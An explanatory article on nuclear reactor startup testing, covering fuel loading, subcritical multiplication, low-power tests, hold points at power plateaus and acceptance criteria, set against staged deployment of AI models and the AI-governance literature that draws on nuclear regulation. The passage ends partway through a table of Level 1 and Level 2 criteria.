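# Nuclear reactor startup testing and power hold points as a model for staged AI deployment

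## What reactor startup testing is and why it is compared with AI deployment

Reactor startup testing is the programme of measurements that the owner of a new nuclear power plant makes between loading the first fuel and running at full power. Operators start the chain reaction at almost no power, raise the power in steps, and stop at set levels until someone has reviewed the results and agreed to continue. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, first issued a guide to these tests in November 1973, according to its list of guides. AI companies often take an approach that looks similar, opening a new model to a few users before opening it to many. The likeness is close enough to ask whether the rules for raising a reactor to full power could also guide how companies widen access to AI.

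### How a reactor makes heat

Most power reactors run on uranium. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, and this fission releases heat and two or three more neutrons. If on average exactly one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself at a steady rate, a state called criticality. This is the normal state of any reactor running steadily, and a reactor can be critical at a millionth of its full power.

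Control rods contain material that absorbs neutrons. Operators push them into the core to slow the reaction and draw them out to let it grow. Coolant, ordinary water in most plants, carries heat away from the fuel to make steam for a turbine. The core's thermal power is the rate at which it produces heat. This is about three times the electrical output, because the turbine turns only about a third of the heat into electricity. Percentages of power in startup testing normally refer to rated thermal power, the maximum that the licence allows.

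Fission also leaves radioactive fragments in the fuel, which keep giving off heat after the control rods stop the chain reaction. This decay heat starts at roughly 6 or 7 percent of the earlier power and falls below 1 percent within about a day. A core that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces around 200 just after shutdown, so the core still needs cooling when the reactor is off.

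Operators raise a new reactor's power slowly in large part because of decay heat. A core that has run only briefly at low power holds few of the fission products that generate this heat, so a mistake early on is less serious than the same mistake after months at full power. The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), known as Regulatory Guide 1.68, gives a related reason: engineers can correct a design or construction fault more easily while few fission products have built up.

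### What the tests add to design review and construction checks

Before fuel goes into the core, engineers and inspectors examine the plant in two other ways. The first is design review, in which the regulator studies documents. The most important of these is the safety analysis, the calculations of how the plant behaves in normal operation and in accidents. The licensee, the company that holds the licence and is responsible for the reactor's safety, has to defend this analysis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that sets international nuclear safety standards, advises regulators to grant a construction licence only if the design suits the site and would be safe to operate as described, and the company can manage the building work.

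Construction checks determine whether the reactor was built as designed. Inspectors watch the welding of the reactor's coolant pipes, test the strength of vessels under pressure, and examine equipment before it leaves the factory. None of this involves a nuclear reaction. A construction licence of the kind the IAEA describes does not allow nuclear material to be put into the core.

Commissioning is the last stage of testing and is done on the working plant. The IAEA's *Commissioning Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) explains the idea with a light switch. Finding the switch on and the lamp lit doesn't prove that the circuit works, because the lamp could be drawing on a different supply or the switch could be stuck. A proper test starts with the switch off and a measured current of zero. The tester then turns the switch on, checks that the lamp lights, that the current is 0.5 amperes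 within 5 percent, and that no other lamp in the building has changed, and then reverses the procedure.

The figure of 0.5 amperes within 5 percent is an acceptance criterion, a limit or range written down before a test that the result must meet. In a nuclear plant, the criteria come from the design and the safety analysis, and the NRC wants them to allow for uncertainties in the accident calculations. Writing the criteria down first prevents testers from choosing limits to fit the results.

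Some aspects of a reactor can be tested only while it is running. The NRC's examples include the performance of the fuel and control rods, the behaviour of the main steam valves at high flow, and the plant's response when the turbine suddenly loses all its electrical load. In the sequence below, such tests come as early as they can be done.

| Phase | What happens | What the staff can learn |
|---|---|---|
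| Tests before fuel | Staff run pumps, valves and electrical systems, first cold and then near working temperature and pressure | Whether the equipment performs without a nuclear reaction |
| Fuel loading | Staff place fuel in the core and keep the reactor shut down | Whether the core matches its design and the instruments can watch it |
| First criticality | Operators let the chain reaction sustain itself for the first time, at almost no power | Whether the core becomes critical where the calculations put it |
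| Low-power tests | Operators keep the reactor normally below 5 percent of rated thermal power | How the core responds to control rods and temperature |
| Power ascension | Operators raise power in steps and test at each one | How the whole plant behaves with real heat and during deliberate upsets |
| Commercial operation | The plant supplies electricity routinely, generally after a trial run at full power | How it ages, through routine tests and maintenance |

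The NRC calls testing before fuel loading preoperational testing, and testing from fuel loading onwards initial startup testing. Companies have typically allowed at least nine months for preoperational testing and three for startup testing, and the NRC expects them to justify much shorter schedules. It also expects companies to order the startup tests so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. Regulators divide the phases slightly differently. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) has a separate phase for tests after fuel loading but before the reactor leaves its shutdown state, and groups the approach to criticality with the low-power tests.

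### What the test programme is for

Regulatory Guide 1.68 gives six objectives for an initial test programme. In slightly simplified form, a licensee should use it to:

1. gain additional assurance that the design is adequate;
2. validate the analytical models, as far as is practical;
3. check that the assumptions behind predicted upsets and accidents are correct, or wrong only on the safe side;
4. gain assurance that the builders followed the design;
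5. familiarise the operating and technical staff with the plant;
6. try out the operating and emergency procedures in use, as far as is practical.

Of the objectives of startup testing, validating the analytical models best explains why testing in steps is worthwhile. These models are sets of equations, usually in software, that predict how the plant will behave. Engineers do not break a large coolant pipe on a working reactor to check that the public would be safe, so that claim rests on calculation, supported by experiments elsewhere. Startup tests compare parts of the calculation with a real plant. If a measurement at 25 percent power agrees with the prediction, engineers have somewhat more reason to trust the same model's prediction for 50 percent. If it disagrees, they have a reason to doubt predictions that they cannot test.

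The startup test programme also has objectives for staff and procedures. The NRC wants the plant's own operators to take part in the tests and in judging the results, so the programme would be incomplete if visiting contractors did all the work, even if every measurement were acceptable.

The guide is not binding, and a company may use other methods if they support the findings the NRC must make before it issues a licence. NRC staff reviewed the 2013 text in February 2023 and found no fault with its technical content, but they decided to revise it, mainly to merge it with related guides and reflect newer international standards. The regulations around it are less settled. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, is part of a wholesale revision of those regulations under Executive Order 14300.

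### Plateaus and hold points

A plateau is a power level at which operators keep the reactor steady while they run tests. A hold point is a stage at which work stops until a named person or body has judged specified results and allowed it to continue. The two often coincide, and people outside the industry tend to confuse them, but operators could stay at a plateau for a week and need nobody's permission to leave it. A hold point can also occur during construction, for example before workers install a major piece of equipment.

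The NRC asks licensees of pressurized-water reactors, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid, to set hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 percent power as a minimum. For boiling-water reactors, in which the water boils in the core, it asks for hold points at suitable combinations of power and coolant flow.

Lifting a hold allows the next stage to begin. NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade publication, reported one such decision at Darlington unit 1, a refurbished reactor in Ontario. A senior CNSC official lifted the third hold, which allowed the owner, Ontario Power Generation, to go above 1 percent of full power, up to a maximum of 35 percent, for further tests. The owner needed one more hold lifted before it could go higher and return the unit to service.

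### Widening access to an AI model in stages

After training a new model, an AI company has to decide who may use it. In staged deployment, the company makes that decision several times. Each stage allows a limited level of access, defined by who may use the model, with what tools and under what safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm, such as training the model to refuse some requests, screening inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers, monitoring, and checking accounts.

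A company might first let only its own staff use a model, then fifty outside security researchers, then business customers who may have the model write code but may not connect it to live systems, and finally the public. After each step, the company reviews what people did with the model. If it finds problems, it can carry out a rollback, which means returning to a narrower stage or withdrawing the model.

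Staged AI deployment resembles power ascension, but the two differ even before risk is considered. Reactor power is a single quantity that instruments can measure. A stage of AI access combines several settings, and a company can loosen one while tightening another, for example by admitting more users but removing a tool, which makes it unclear whether the new stage is higher or lower than the old one. A company can roll back access while the model runs on computers it controls, but not after it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone may have kept a copy.

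### Who has borrowed from nuclear regulation, and what they took

Writers on AI have long drawn analogies to nuclear technology, mostly to bombs and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Works on the early years cover episodes such as the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret and the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Works on security adapt ideas such as deterrence.

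The best-known nuclear models for AI governance come from arms control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, includes an appendix that compares uranium and enrichment plants with computing power and data centres. Both require heavy investment, come in measurable grades, and lead to products with safe and harmful uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also draws on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on the grounds that training the largest AI models requires computing facilities that are few, costly and easy to detect. The critics Hatz cites reply that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material, that private companies lead the field, and that governments do not share a view of the danger as they did after Hiroshima.

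Startup testing checks whether a particular reactor behaves as its owner predicted, while arms control deals with who may have a technology and whether rivals keep their promises. A company testing its own model on its own computers does not have to inspect a rival state, so a good part of the case against an "IAEA for AI" does not apply to the comparison with startup testing. Other objections still apply. Hatz notes that AI systems are hard to see into and that their safety goals can be ambiguous, and either problem would make an acceptance criterion difficult to write.

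The domestic safety group is relatively new. Its members have borrowed several ideas from nuclear power and other hazardous industries: risk thresholds that a developer must show it can meet, strong external regulators, liability rules and incident reporting. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build very advanced AI, also draws on nuclear regulation. It cites the NRC's requirement that designers show an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years, and asks a board to set thresholds for AI. It also says that nobody can yet write a full safety case, a complete argument that a system is safe, for models much more advanced than today's. If so, an AI test programme would often have no equivalent of the safety analysis that a reactor's startup tests check.

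*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) comes closer to the test programme. It describes how nuclear engineers combine estimates of the likelihood of various accidents with worst-case calculations that must stay within preset limits, such as a maximum fuel temperature. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explicitly draw on civilian reactors rather than the arms race. They note that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm by third parties if it failed to provide adequate security, and they would hold AI companies responsible for misuse on the same principle.

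By contrast, *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) takes from the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 the lesson that adding safety devices to an inherently unsafe reactor is insufficient, and argues for building human values into a model from the start of its training. This criticism applies to staged deployment, because most of its safeguards are also additions. But better design does not necessarily make stages unnecessary. The NRC expects extra first-of-a-kind tests for new reactors with passive safety systems, which rely more on natural forces such as gravity than on pumps.

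Hatz's review does not mention startup testing, so the comparison has little literature of its own. Hatz argues that nuclear history can supply concepts and warnings even where the nuclear and AI fields differ a great deal, but that transferring a policy directly would require close similarity. Hold points for AI would be a direct transfer, so the comparison requires a closer similarity than most earlier uses of the analogy did.

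Reactor startup and AI deployment differ most in how much the harm depends on people. A reactor fault causes harm mostly through heat, pressure and the escape of radioactive material, and engineers can calculate much of this before anyone loads fuel. Much of the harm from an AI model depends on its users, who include fraudsters, hackers and people who act on bad medical advice. Fifty vetted testers do not behave like fifty million strangers, and no physical law can be used to predict one group's behavior from the other's, so a company that widens access in stages needs some other reason to think that what it learned from the testers will hold for everyone else.

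## Fuel loading, first criticality and low-power testing

Engineers starting a reactor can use a physical law to predict the next step from the last one. The law describes how neutrons multiply in a core that cannot yet sustain a chain reaction, and engineers begin using it while they are still loading fuel.

### Loading the fuel

The core of a large pressurized-water reactor holds roughly 150 to 200 fuel assemblies, which are bundles of metal tubes filled with uranium pellets. Workers lower them into the reactor vessel one at a time. Each assembly brings the core closer to criticality, and the main danger is that the core becomes critical by accident while the vessel is open and people are working above it. Control rods guard against this, as does boron, a neutron-absorbing element that operators of pressurized-water reactors dissolve in the water.

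The NRC asks the crew to monitor neutrons continuously during loading. Whenever the work could affect the reaction, at least two detectors should normally be running in a pressurized-water reactor and three in a boiling-water reactor, and one channel should give an audible signal in the control room. Fresh uranium emits few neutrons, so operators put a neutron source in the core to give the detectors a measurable signal. The crew checks the detectors against a source, typically within the 8 or 12 hours before loading starts, and repeats the check after a delay of that length.

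Several other systems have to work before the crew loads the first fuel assembly. The crew tests the radiation monitors that trigger the evacuation alarm, does dry runs with the fuel-handling machinery, and makes sure it can inject extra boron in an emergency. It locks out pumps and valves that could let in plain water and dilute the boron. If the control rods are in service during loading, the automatic shutdown should normally act at no more than 1 percent of full power.

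Under the guidance, a senior licensed operator supervises the first loading and has no other duties at the time. At least two people work wherever the crew handles fuel, and they stay in continuous voice contact with the control room. People on duty day after day should not normally work more than 12 hours in 24. Someone visually checks that each assembly is seated and oriented correctly, and the licensee has the positions verified independently.

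Before loading begins, engineers predict how the neutron count should change as each batch goes in, or they use the counts from an earlier loading of an essentially identical core. They also decide which events will stop the work. The NRC's examples are an unexpected change in the count, a lost voice link, a broken detector and a fault in the emergency boron system. The procedure lists the actions or approvals needed before loading resumes, so any of these events creates an unscheduled hold point.

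Once all the fuel is in place, the crew tests the systems that stop the reaction. An operator or an automatic system can scram the reactor, which means inserting all the control rods at once. The crew measures how long each rod takes to insert, as far as practical with the reactor both cold and hot and the coolant both still and flowing. If a rod's time is more than two standard deviations from the average, the crew retests it, for example three more times. The crew also checks the automatic shutdown signals, the circuit breakers that drop the rods, and the manual scram.

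### Predicting criticality from below

Engineers describe a core by its multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At criticality, k is 1. When k is below 1, any group of neutrons produces some descendants and then dies out, but a source keeps supplying new neutrons. The core therefore settles at a steady neutron level that is higher than the source alone would produce. Engineers call this subcritical multiplication.

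In DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication Factor* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, a source adds 100 neutrons per generation to a core with k of 0.6. The second generation has the 100 new neutrons and 60 descendants of the earlier ones, making 160. The third has 196, the eighth has 247, and the total levels off at 250. The multiplication, M, is the sum of all these shrinking contributions:

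M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

When k is 0.6, M is 2.5. As k approaches 1, M grows without limit, so the neutron level climbs steeply before the core is critical. In an example from DOE's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), a source of 1,000 neutrons a second produces a neutron level of 2,500 at k = 0.6 and 71,400 at k = 0.986.

Neutron multiplication, M, grows without limit as the core approaches criticality, so operators plot its inverse, 1/M, which equals 1 − k and falls to zero at criticality. They do not need to know k or the fraction of neutrons that reaches the detector, because they divide the first count by each later count, and the unknown factors cancel as long as the source and detectors stay in place. If the crew moves a detector during loading, the count changes even though the core has not, and the crew has to rescale the later counts.

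Suppose that a crew approaches criticality by diluting the boron, and sets the first count to 100.

| Boron (parts per million) | Relative count | 1/M (first count divided by this count) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1,600 | 167 | 0.6 |
| 1,200 | 500 | 0.2 |

Between 2,000 and 1,600 ppm, 1/M falls from 1 to 0.6. At that rate it would reach zero, the point of criticality, near 1,000 ppm. The count at 1,200 ppm gives 0.2, which lies on the same line. If k was 0.90 at the start, it is now 0.98, and the operators have tested their estimate of the critical concentration once, with 200 ppm still to go.

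Real plots often curve. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* gives data for a startup in which operators withdraw control rods. The detector reads 50 counts per second at the start, 55 after two inches of withdrawal and 67 after four. A line through the first two points reaches zero at 22 inches, but a line through the second and third reaches it at about 13. The plot curves because rods have little effect while their tips are near the edge of the core, where there are few neutrons, and more effect as the tips move further in. The early estimate was too high, so operators relying on it could reach criticality sooner than they expected. This is a good reason to withdraw the rods in small steps and redraw the line after each one.

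Operators also have to wait between steps for the neutron level to settle. DOE's handbook gives this time as one or two minutes, and longer close to criticality, because more generations of neutrons contribute to the total. An operator who reads the detector too soon gets a low count, and the extrapolated line then puts criticality later than it will occur.

By the same arithmetic, whenever the neutron count rate doubles, the core has covered about half of its remaining distance to criticality, which gives operators a simple check. DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993) gives an example in which the rate rises from 42 to 83 counts per second as operators halve that distance.

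### Limits on the first approach

Engineers predict the boron concentration and rod position at which the reactor should become critical, and the NRC wants the licensee to decide in advance what to do if the reactor departs from the prediction. A reactor that becomes critical too early may contain a misplaced assembly or weaker control rods than its designers assumed. The crew follows the rod sequence it will use in later startups, so the first approach also tests the routine procedure. If the crew plans to reach criticality by diluting boron, it withdraws the control rods before diluting so they are ready to drop back in.

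The inverse-count method needs a usable count, so the NRC asks for at least half a count per second on the startup detectors and a signal-to-noise ratio above 2 before the startup begins. At half a count per second, ten minutes of counting gives about 300 counts, with random variation of around 6 percent. At a ratio of 2, neutrons cause two of every three counts. The rest do not increase as the core nears criticality, so they hide part of the rise. If the neutron count doubles, the total goes up by only two thirds, and the plot again predicts criticality later than it will occur.

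In its guide, the NRC also asks operators to avoid a reactor period shorter than approximately 30 seconds as the reactor passes through criticality. The period, T, is the time in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of e, about 2.718, so a tenfold increase takes T × ln 10, or about 2.303 × T. A 30-second period therefore corresponds to about 0.87 decades (factors of ten) per minute. This is slightly slower than the one decade per minute that the guide also mentions, which corresponds to a period of about 26 seconds.

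At a steady 30-second period, a reactor would take about seven minutes to rise from a hundred-millionth of full power to 1 percent, which gives operators time to see what is happening and respond. They have this time only because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.65 percent with uranium-235 fuel, comes from fission products that decay seconds after the fission. If the core became critical without these delayed neutrons, power could multiply many times within a second. At a 30-second period, k is somewhat under 0.2 percent above 1, roughly a quarter of the way to that condition.

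Operators lower the automatic shutdown settings, or trips, for the first startup. The neutron-level trips should be at their lowest value, about 5 to 20 percent of full power, and the emergency boron system should be ready. Before the approach to criticality begins, the crew closes the containment, the strong building around the reactor that holds in radioactive material.

### What crews test below 5 percent

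The NRC's *Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Loading* (1988) describes typical practice in the United States. Crews did many of the low-power tests at less than 1 percent of rated power and finished those at the highest levels, typically 3 to 4 percent, within a day or two. Measurements are cleaner at very low power because the fuel hardly warms up, so when the crew moves a control rod, the rod causes nearly all of the change in the neutron level.

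Some tests measure reactivity coefficients, which express how much a change in conditions, such as warmer coolant, raises or lowers k. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium more readily. As water warms, it expands and slows fewer neutrons, so in most conditions heating weakens the reaction, which tends to stabilize the reactor. Dissolved boron has the opposite effect because the expanding water carries some of it out of the core, so with enough boron, warming could strengthen the reaction. Crews of pressurized-water reactors therefore measure the net effect of warming over the range of temperatures and boron concentrations at which the reactor may first become critical. They typically change the water temperature by a few degrees and record the response.

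Crews also measure the control rods' worth, which is how much a rod or group of rods reduces reactivity. The accident calculations assume that the reactor can shut down even if the most effective rod sticks outside the core. If the rods are weaker than the designers calculated, the shutdown margin may be too small, and operators may have to limit how far they insert the rods during normal operation so that enough worth remains for a shutdown.

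Crews map the flux distribution, which is where the neutrons are in the core, to find faults that nobody can see once the vessel is closed. Workers may have put an assembly in the wrong place, or the factory may have supplied fuel of the wrong enrichment (share of uranium-235). A control rod may have come loose from its drive, so that it stays in the core while the control room shows it withdrawn. Each of these faults distorts the map. If the detectors inside the core are not sensitive enough at very low power, the NRC allows crews to make the map at a higher level.

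If the crew has not yet timed the scram with the coolant at normal operating temperature, it does so now, because the accident calculations assume that the rods are inserted within a set time, and heat can change the clearances they fall through.

In the natural circulation test of a pressurized-water reactor, operators stop the main coolant pumps and check that the water keeps circulating because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. This flow would have to carry away decay heat if the plant lost power to its pumps. A reactor at a few percent of power produces a suitable amount of heat for the test. The NRC accepts a comparison with an earlier plant of similar design in place of the test if the measured flow data support the comparison.

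The other low-power tests mostly need heat from the reactor. Crews can now run steam-driven pumps on the reactor's own steam and check the relief valves at working temperature. They also compare the plant's radiation monitors with laboratory samples. No single neutron detector covers the whole range from startup to full power, so crews check that the most sensitive detectors still give readings when the next set begins to register. In an email of 7 March 2023 titled *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant ~ Unit 3 Combined License*, Gleaves, an NRC project manager, acknowledged that the owner of Vogtle Unit 3, a new reactor in Georgia, had reported finishing its first criticality and low-power tests.

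### Why low power limits the consequences

The NRC had to defend the 5 percent level in 1988, when it decided that it could allow low-power testing without first reviewing a plant's arrangements for promptly alerting the public. It received nearly 1,700 comments, many of them about the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. The commission argued that an accident at low power would do less harm and be easier to stop, because the reactor would contain fewer fission products, place less demand on safety systems, and give operators more time to act. It accepted that crews are less experienced at this stage and that more defects may remain undiscovered, so some kinds of fault may be more likely.

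A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. Take a core rated at 3,400 megawatts of heat, so that 5 percent is 170 megawatts. A standard approximation for decay heat is

P = 0.066 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + r)^(−0.2)]

where P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and r is the time that the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The table compares a core that ran for a year at full power with one that ran for two weeks at 5 percent, ten hours after each shuts down.

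| | One year at full power | Two weeks at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Power before shutdown | 3,400 MW | 170 MW |
| Decay heat after 10 hours | about 20 MW | about 0.7 MW |
| Cold water needed to absorb it by boiling | about 480 litres a minute | about 16 litres a minute |
| Warming of 200 tonnes of coolant if nothing removes the heat | almost 90°C an hour | about 3°C an hour |
| Iodine-131 at shutdown, relative to the full-power core | 100 | 3.5 |
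| Caesium-137 at shutdown, relative to the full-power core | 100 | 0.2 |

The NRC's estimate is consistent with this. It put the flow needed ten hours after a loss of coolant at less than 10 gallons (38 litres) a minute for a typical pressurized-water reactor that had been operating at 5 percent power. The formula gives about 24 litres a minute even if the core had run at that level for a year. The plant's ordinary pumps for topping up the coolant can supply much more. The commission also estimated that operators would have at least ten hours to act, even in an unlikely sequence that ended with fission products escaping into the containment.

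Some commenters objected that a core at 5 percent power builds up a substantial amount of biologically harmful fission products within eight to forty days. They were right about iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid. Its half-life is eight days, so it reaches half of its final level in eight days and about 97 percent in forty. After that, running at 5 percent instead of full power reduces the amount of iodine-131 only by the ratio of the powers, a factor of 20, which is the reduction the NRC claimed for continuous operation. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and builds up almost in proportion to the total energy produced, so a short run at low power leaves very little of it. The benefit therefore depends on the time spent at 5 percent as well as on the power. The NRC expected low-power operation to last a few weeks at most, because running for longer would not be economical, and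 said it would license such operation only for fuel loading, testing and training.

Another objection was that low-power testing is riskier than normal operation because crews deliberately switch off some safety systems. The NRC agreed that crews may do this, but answered that the reactor produces little heat, that there are several ways to remove it, and that staff follow special procedures and watch these tests closely. This is a reasonable answer about heat, but low power alone does not protect against a sudden surge in the reaction, which could end the low-power condition within seconds. The reactor's physics and fast shutdown provide that protection. The commission relied on both when commenters raised Chernobyl, and added that the Soviet reactor had earlier run at full power and held far more fission products.

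Under US federal rules, a licence for fuel loading or operation at up to 5 percent of rated power still needs no federal review of emergency preparedness outside the plant. This is based on a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations, checked in August 2026.

### Never relying entirely on untested equipment

Startup tests check some of the equipment that would protect the plant if a test went wrong, so the NRC does not want safety to depend entirely on untested equipment.

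The first approach to criticality tests the core itself, so protection has to come from other systems. By then the crew has timed the control rods, tested the breakers that release them, and confirmed that operators can scram the reactor by hand. If the rods fail, emergency boron can stop the reaction. The natural circulation test likewise depends on a flow of water that the crew has not yet seen in this plant, but the coolant pumps have already run, the operators can shut down the reactor, and the core is producing only a few percent of its rated heat.

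The word "entirely" allows for equipment that crews cannot fully test. They can run the emergency cooling pumps and measure their flow, but engineers must calculate whether the system would keep up with a broken coolant pipe. Decay heat is low during the first tests, so an error in that calculation would matter less.

The rule also applies in licensing. In *Initial Test Programs*, a chapter of the NRC's safety evaluation for the two new Vogtle reactors, the staff looked for enough detail to show that the order of the tests followed it. The company also proposed controls for taking credit for tests of new features that other AP1000 reactors had already passed. Such credit can let a plant skip a test, but only if its reactor was built like the one tested, which the plant's own construction checks and remaining tests have to establish.

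## Power increases, acceptance criteria and failed tests

The licensee has to evaluate and approve the low-power results before the reactor goes above 5 percent power. Above that level, the reactor makes enough steam to turn the turbine, and a disturbance in the turbine hall or on the grid reaches the core as a change in pressure, temperature or flow. The crew therefore tests the reactor together with the rest of the plant. At each power plateau, the crew measures the plant under steady conditions, disturbs it on purpose, and compares both sets of results with predictions.

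### What happens at a plateau

Operators let the plant settle until temperatures and pressures stop drifting. Engineers then calculate the core's thermal power from a heat balance, using the flow and temperature of the water going in and the steam coming out. Neutron detectors respond much faster, but their readings have to be scaled to a known power, so the crew adjusts them to match the heat balance. Clinton, a boiling-water reactor in Illinois, planned to do this on most shifts and after every major change in power, according to the plant's *Initial Test Program* (2009), a historical chapter of its safety report.

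The most useful measurement at steady power is the map of power within the core, because it lets engineers predict conditions at higher power. At Limerick 1, a boiling-water reactor in Pennsylvania, no foot of fuel rod was allowed to produce more than 13.4 kilowatts of heat, according to Philadelphia Electric Company's *Report of Initial Plant Startup* (1986). If a crew with this limit measured 6.2 kilowatts at the hottest spot at 50 percent power, and the pattern stayed the same, that spot would produce 12.4 kilowatts at full power, which is within the limit. A measurement of 6.9 would project to 13.8, and the crew would know about the problem while the reactor was still at half power.

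The crew then deliberately disturbs the plant by stopping a pump, closing a valve or opening an electrical breaker, and instruments record its response. The NRC wants these tests to cover events that a plant can expect in its lifetime, such as a scram, a turbine trip (a sudden stop of the turbine) or the loss of a feedwater pump, which returns water to be boiled again. It also tells licensees not to run a test that nobody has analysed or that falls outside the assumptions of the accident calculations, so the crew needs a prediction of the plant's response before it causes a disturbance.

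Comparing the results with the predictions takes some judgement. The NRC warns its inspectors in *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections* (2019) that readings which are individually within expectations may together indicate something unexpected. For example, five temperatures can each pass even though all are slightly high, a pattern that is unlikely to be chance.

After each stage, the test team reviews the results, radiation levels, and any instability or anomalies in the core, and confirms whether testing can move to the next power level. At Limerick, a review could start only after the crew had carried out or formally deferred every test due at that plateau, the company had approved the results and any changes to the tests, and staff had resolved any reports of problems. The company finished one such review on 23 September 1985 and began testing at the next plateau the following day. The next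 section discusses who should have the authority to lift the hold.

### Which tests belong at which power

The NRC gives approximate power levels for many of the tests. If it gives no level, the licensee should do the test at the lowest practical power.

| Power | Examples of tests |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20 percent | Loss of the turbine generator and all outside electricity at the same time |
| 25 percent | First full comparison of the core's power distribution with its design; load swings; steam valves |
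| 50 percent | Repeat of the core measurements and load swings; effect of one fully inserted control rod; loss of a feedwater heater; radiation surveys |
| 75 percent | Repeat of the core measurements and load swings; control of xenon in pressurized-water reactors (75 to 85 percent) |
| 90 percent | Second test of the loss of a feedwater heater |
| 100 percent | Repeat of the core measurements and load swings; turbine trip; full load rejection; closure of all the main steam isolation valves; loss of coolant pumps |

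Load swings are planned changes in the plant's electrical output, some sudden and some gradual. Xenon-135 is a fission product that absorbs neutrons very strongly. It builds up and decays over hours, and in a large reactor it can make the power shift back and forth between the top and bottom of the core.

There is a good reason to test the loss of outside electricity early, although the NRC does not state it. The main pumps stop and the emergency diesel generators have to start, so the test depends on many systems working in the right order. At 10 to 20 percent power, the main generator can already supply the grid, which makes the test realistic, but the core will produce little decay heat if something fails. When Limerick's crew did this test at 20 percent, the reactor scrammed because the water level in the vessel fell, and the company counted the scram as planned.

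Other tests need full power because the plant responds differently at low and high power. When a turbine trips, valves cut off its steam. Limerick had a bypass that could send up to 25 percent of full steam flow around the turbine to the condenser, which turns steam back into water. When the crew tripped the turbine at 21.5 percent power, the bypass could take all the steam. The crew repeated the trip at 50, 75 and 99 percent, and each time the reactor scrammed.

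| Power at the trip | Steam the bypass could not take, as a share of full flow |
|---|---|
| 21.5 percent | None |
| 50 percent | About 25 percent |
| 75 percent | About 50 percent |
| 99 percent | About 74 percent |

At 99 percent power, the excess steam was about 1,300 kilograms a second. In a boiling-water reactor, this steam raises the pressure, which collapses some of the bubbles in the core. Water slows neutrons better than steam does, so the reaction speeds up for a moment, and the scram and relief valves have to stop it. The first test, at 21.5 percent, produced no excess steam, so an engineer could not have extrapolated from it alone to the last one. The tests at 50 and 75 percent measured the effect while it was smaller.

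Full load rejection is a similar upset that starts on the electrical side. A breaker opens, the generator has nothing to supply, and the turbine speeds up until its valves cut off the steam. The NRC wants the licensee to open the breaker in the way that would cause the highest credible turbine speed, with the plant's electrical systems set up as they normally are at full power. A test of the coolant pumps also belongs at 100 percent power, because when they stop, the flow falls over seconds while the fuel is still giving off heat at close to its maximum rate. This combination is less severe at any lower power.

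### How engineers set the criteria

Engineers need two numbers for each important measurement. The first is a prediction of what the plant will do. The NRC says this prediction should use real or expected values for things like flow rates and pump behaviour, and the actual state of the plant on the day of the test. The second is the acceptance criterion, which allows for uncertainties in the accident calculations.

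Suppose designers expect the control rods to be fully inserted in 1.8 seconds. The accident calculations conservatively assume 2.5 seconds, and the timing equipment can be wrong by 0.1 seconds, so the limit on the measured time is 2.4 seconds. If the crew measures 2.2 seconds, the rods are fast enough to protect the core, but they are 0.4 seconds slower than expected, and the difference must have a cause.

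Engineers would never notice if they compared the result only with the 2.5 seconds in the accident calculations. Those calculations use deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so a plant should nearly always do better than they predict, and passing that comparison is weak evidence that the engineers understand the plant. The same idea applies to tests of the core's physics. Under a standard for pressurized-water reactors from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2018), these tests succeed when the results agree with the predictions within criteria set beforehand.

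The NRC wants the main design companies to help set the limits because they know what the accident calculations assume. In the *Design Control Document/Tier 2* for the ABWR, an advanced boiling-water reactor, the supplier of the reactor system provides the objectives and acceptance criteria for its equipment and, where needed, a method for adjusting results from tests that the crew could not run under the design conditions. Setting this method in advance is almost as important as setting the limit in advance, since an engineer who chooses the adjustment after the test can often determine whether it passes.

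NRC inspectors check that the test procedure names the source of the acceptance criteria for critical variables. At Clinton, some criteria required only that equipment work "as designed", and the plant listed the specifications and drawings that defined the phrase. Without that list, the people running the test would have had considerable freedom to decide what the design required.

### Criteria that stop the work and criteria that start an investigation

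Clinton and Limerick both used two levels of acceptance criteria, Level 1 and Level 2. A Level 1 criterion normally relates to the design value of some quantity in the plant. If the plant missed one, the operators would put it in a suitable hold condition until staff had resolved the problem, though they could still run tests compatible with the hold. Philadelphia Electric Company's version of the rule then required the crew to repeat the relevant tests to show that the plant met the criterion.

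A Level 2 criterion concerned how well engineers expected a system to perform. Missing one did not necessarily change the test schedule, but engineers had to investigate the measurements and the prediction methods.

| What the crew measured | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity of the core | At least 0.38 percent below critical, even with the strongest control rod out | Critical within 1 percent of the prediction |
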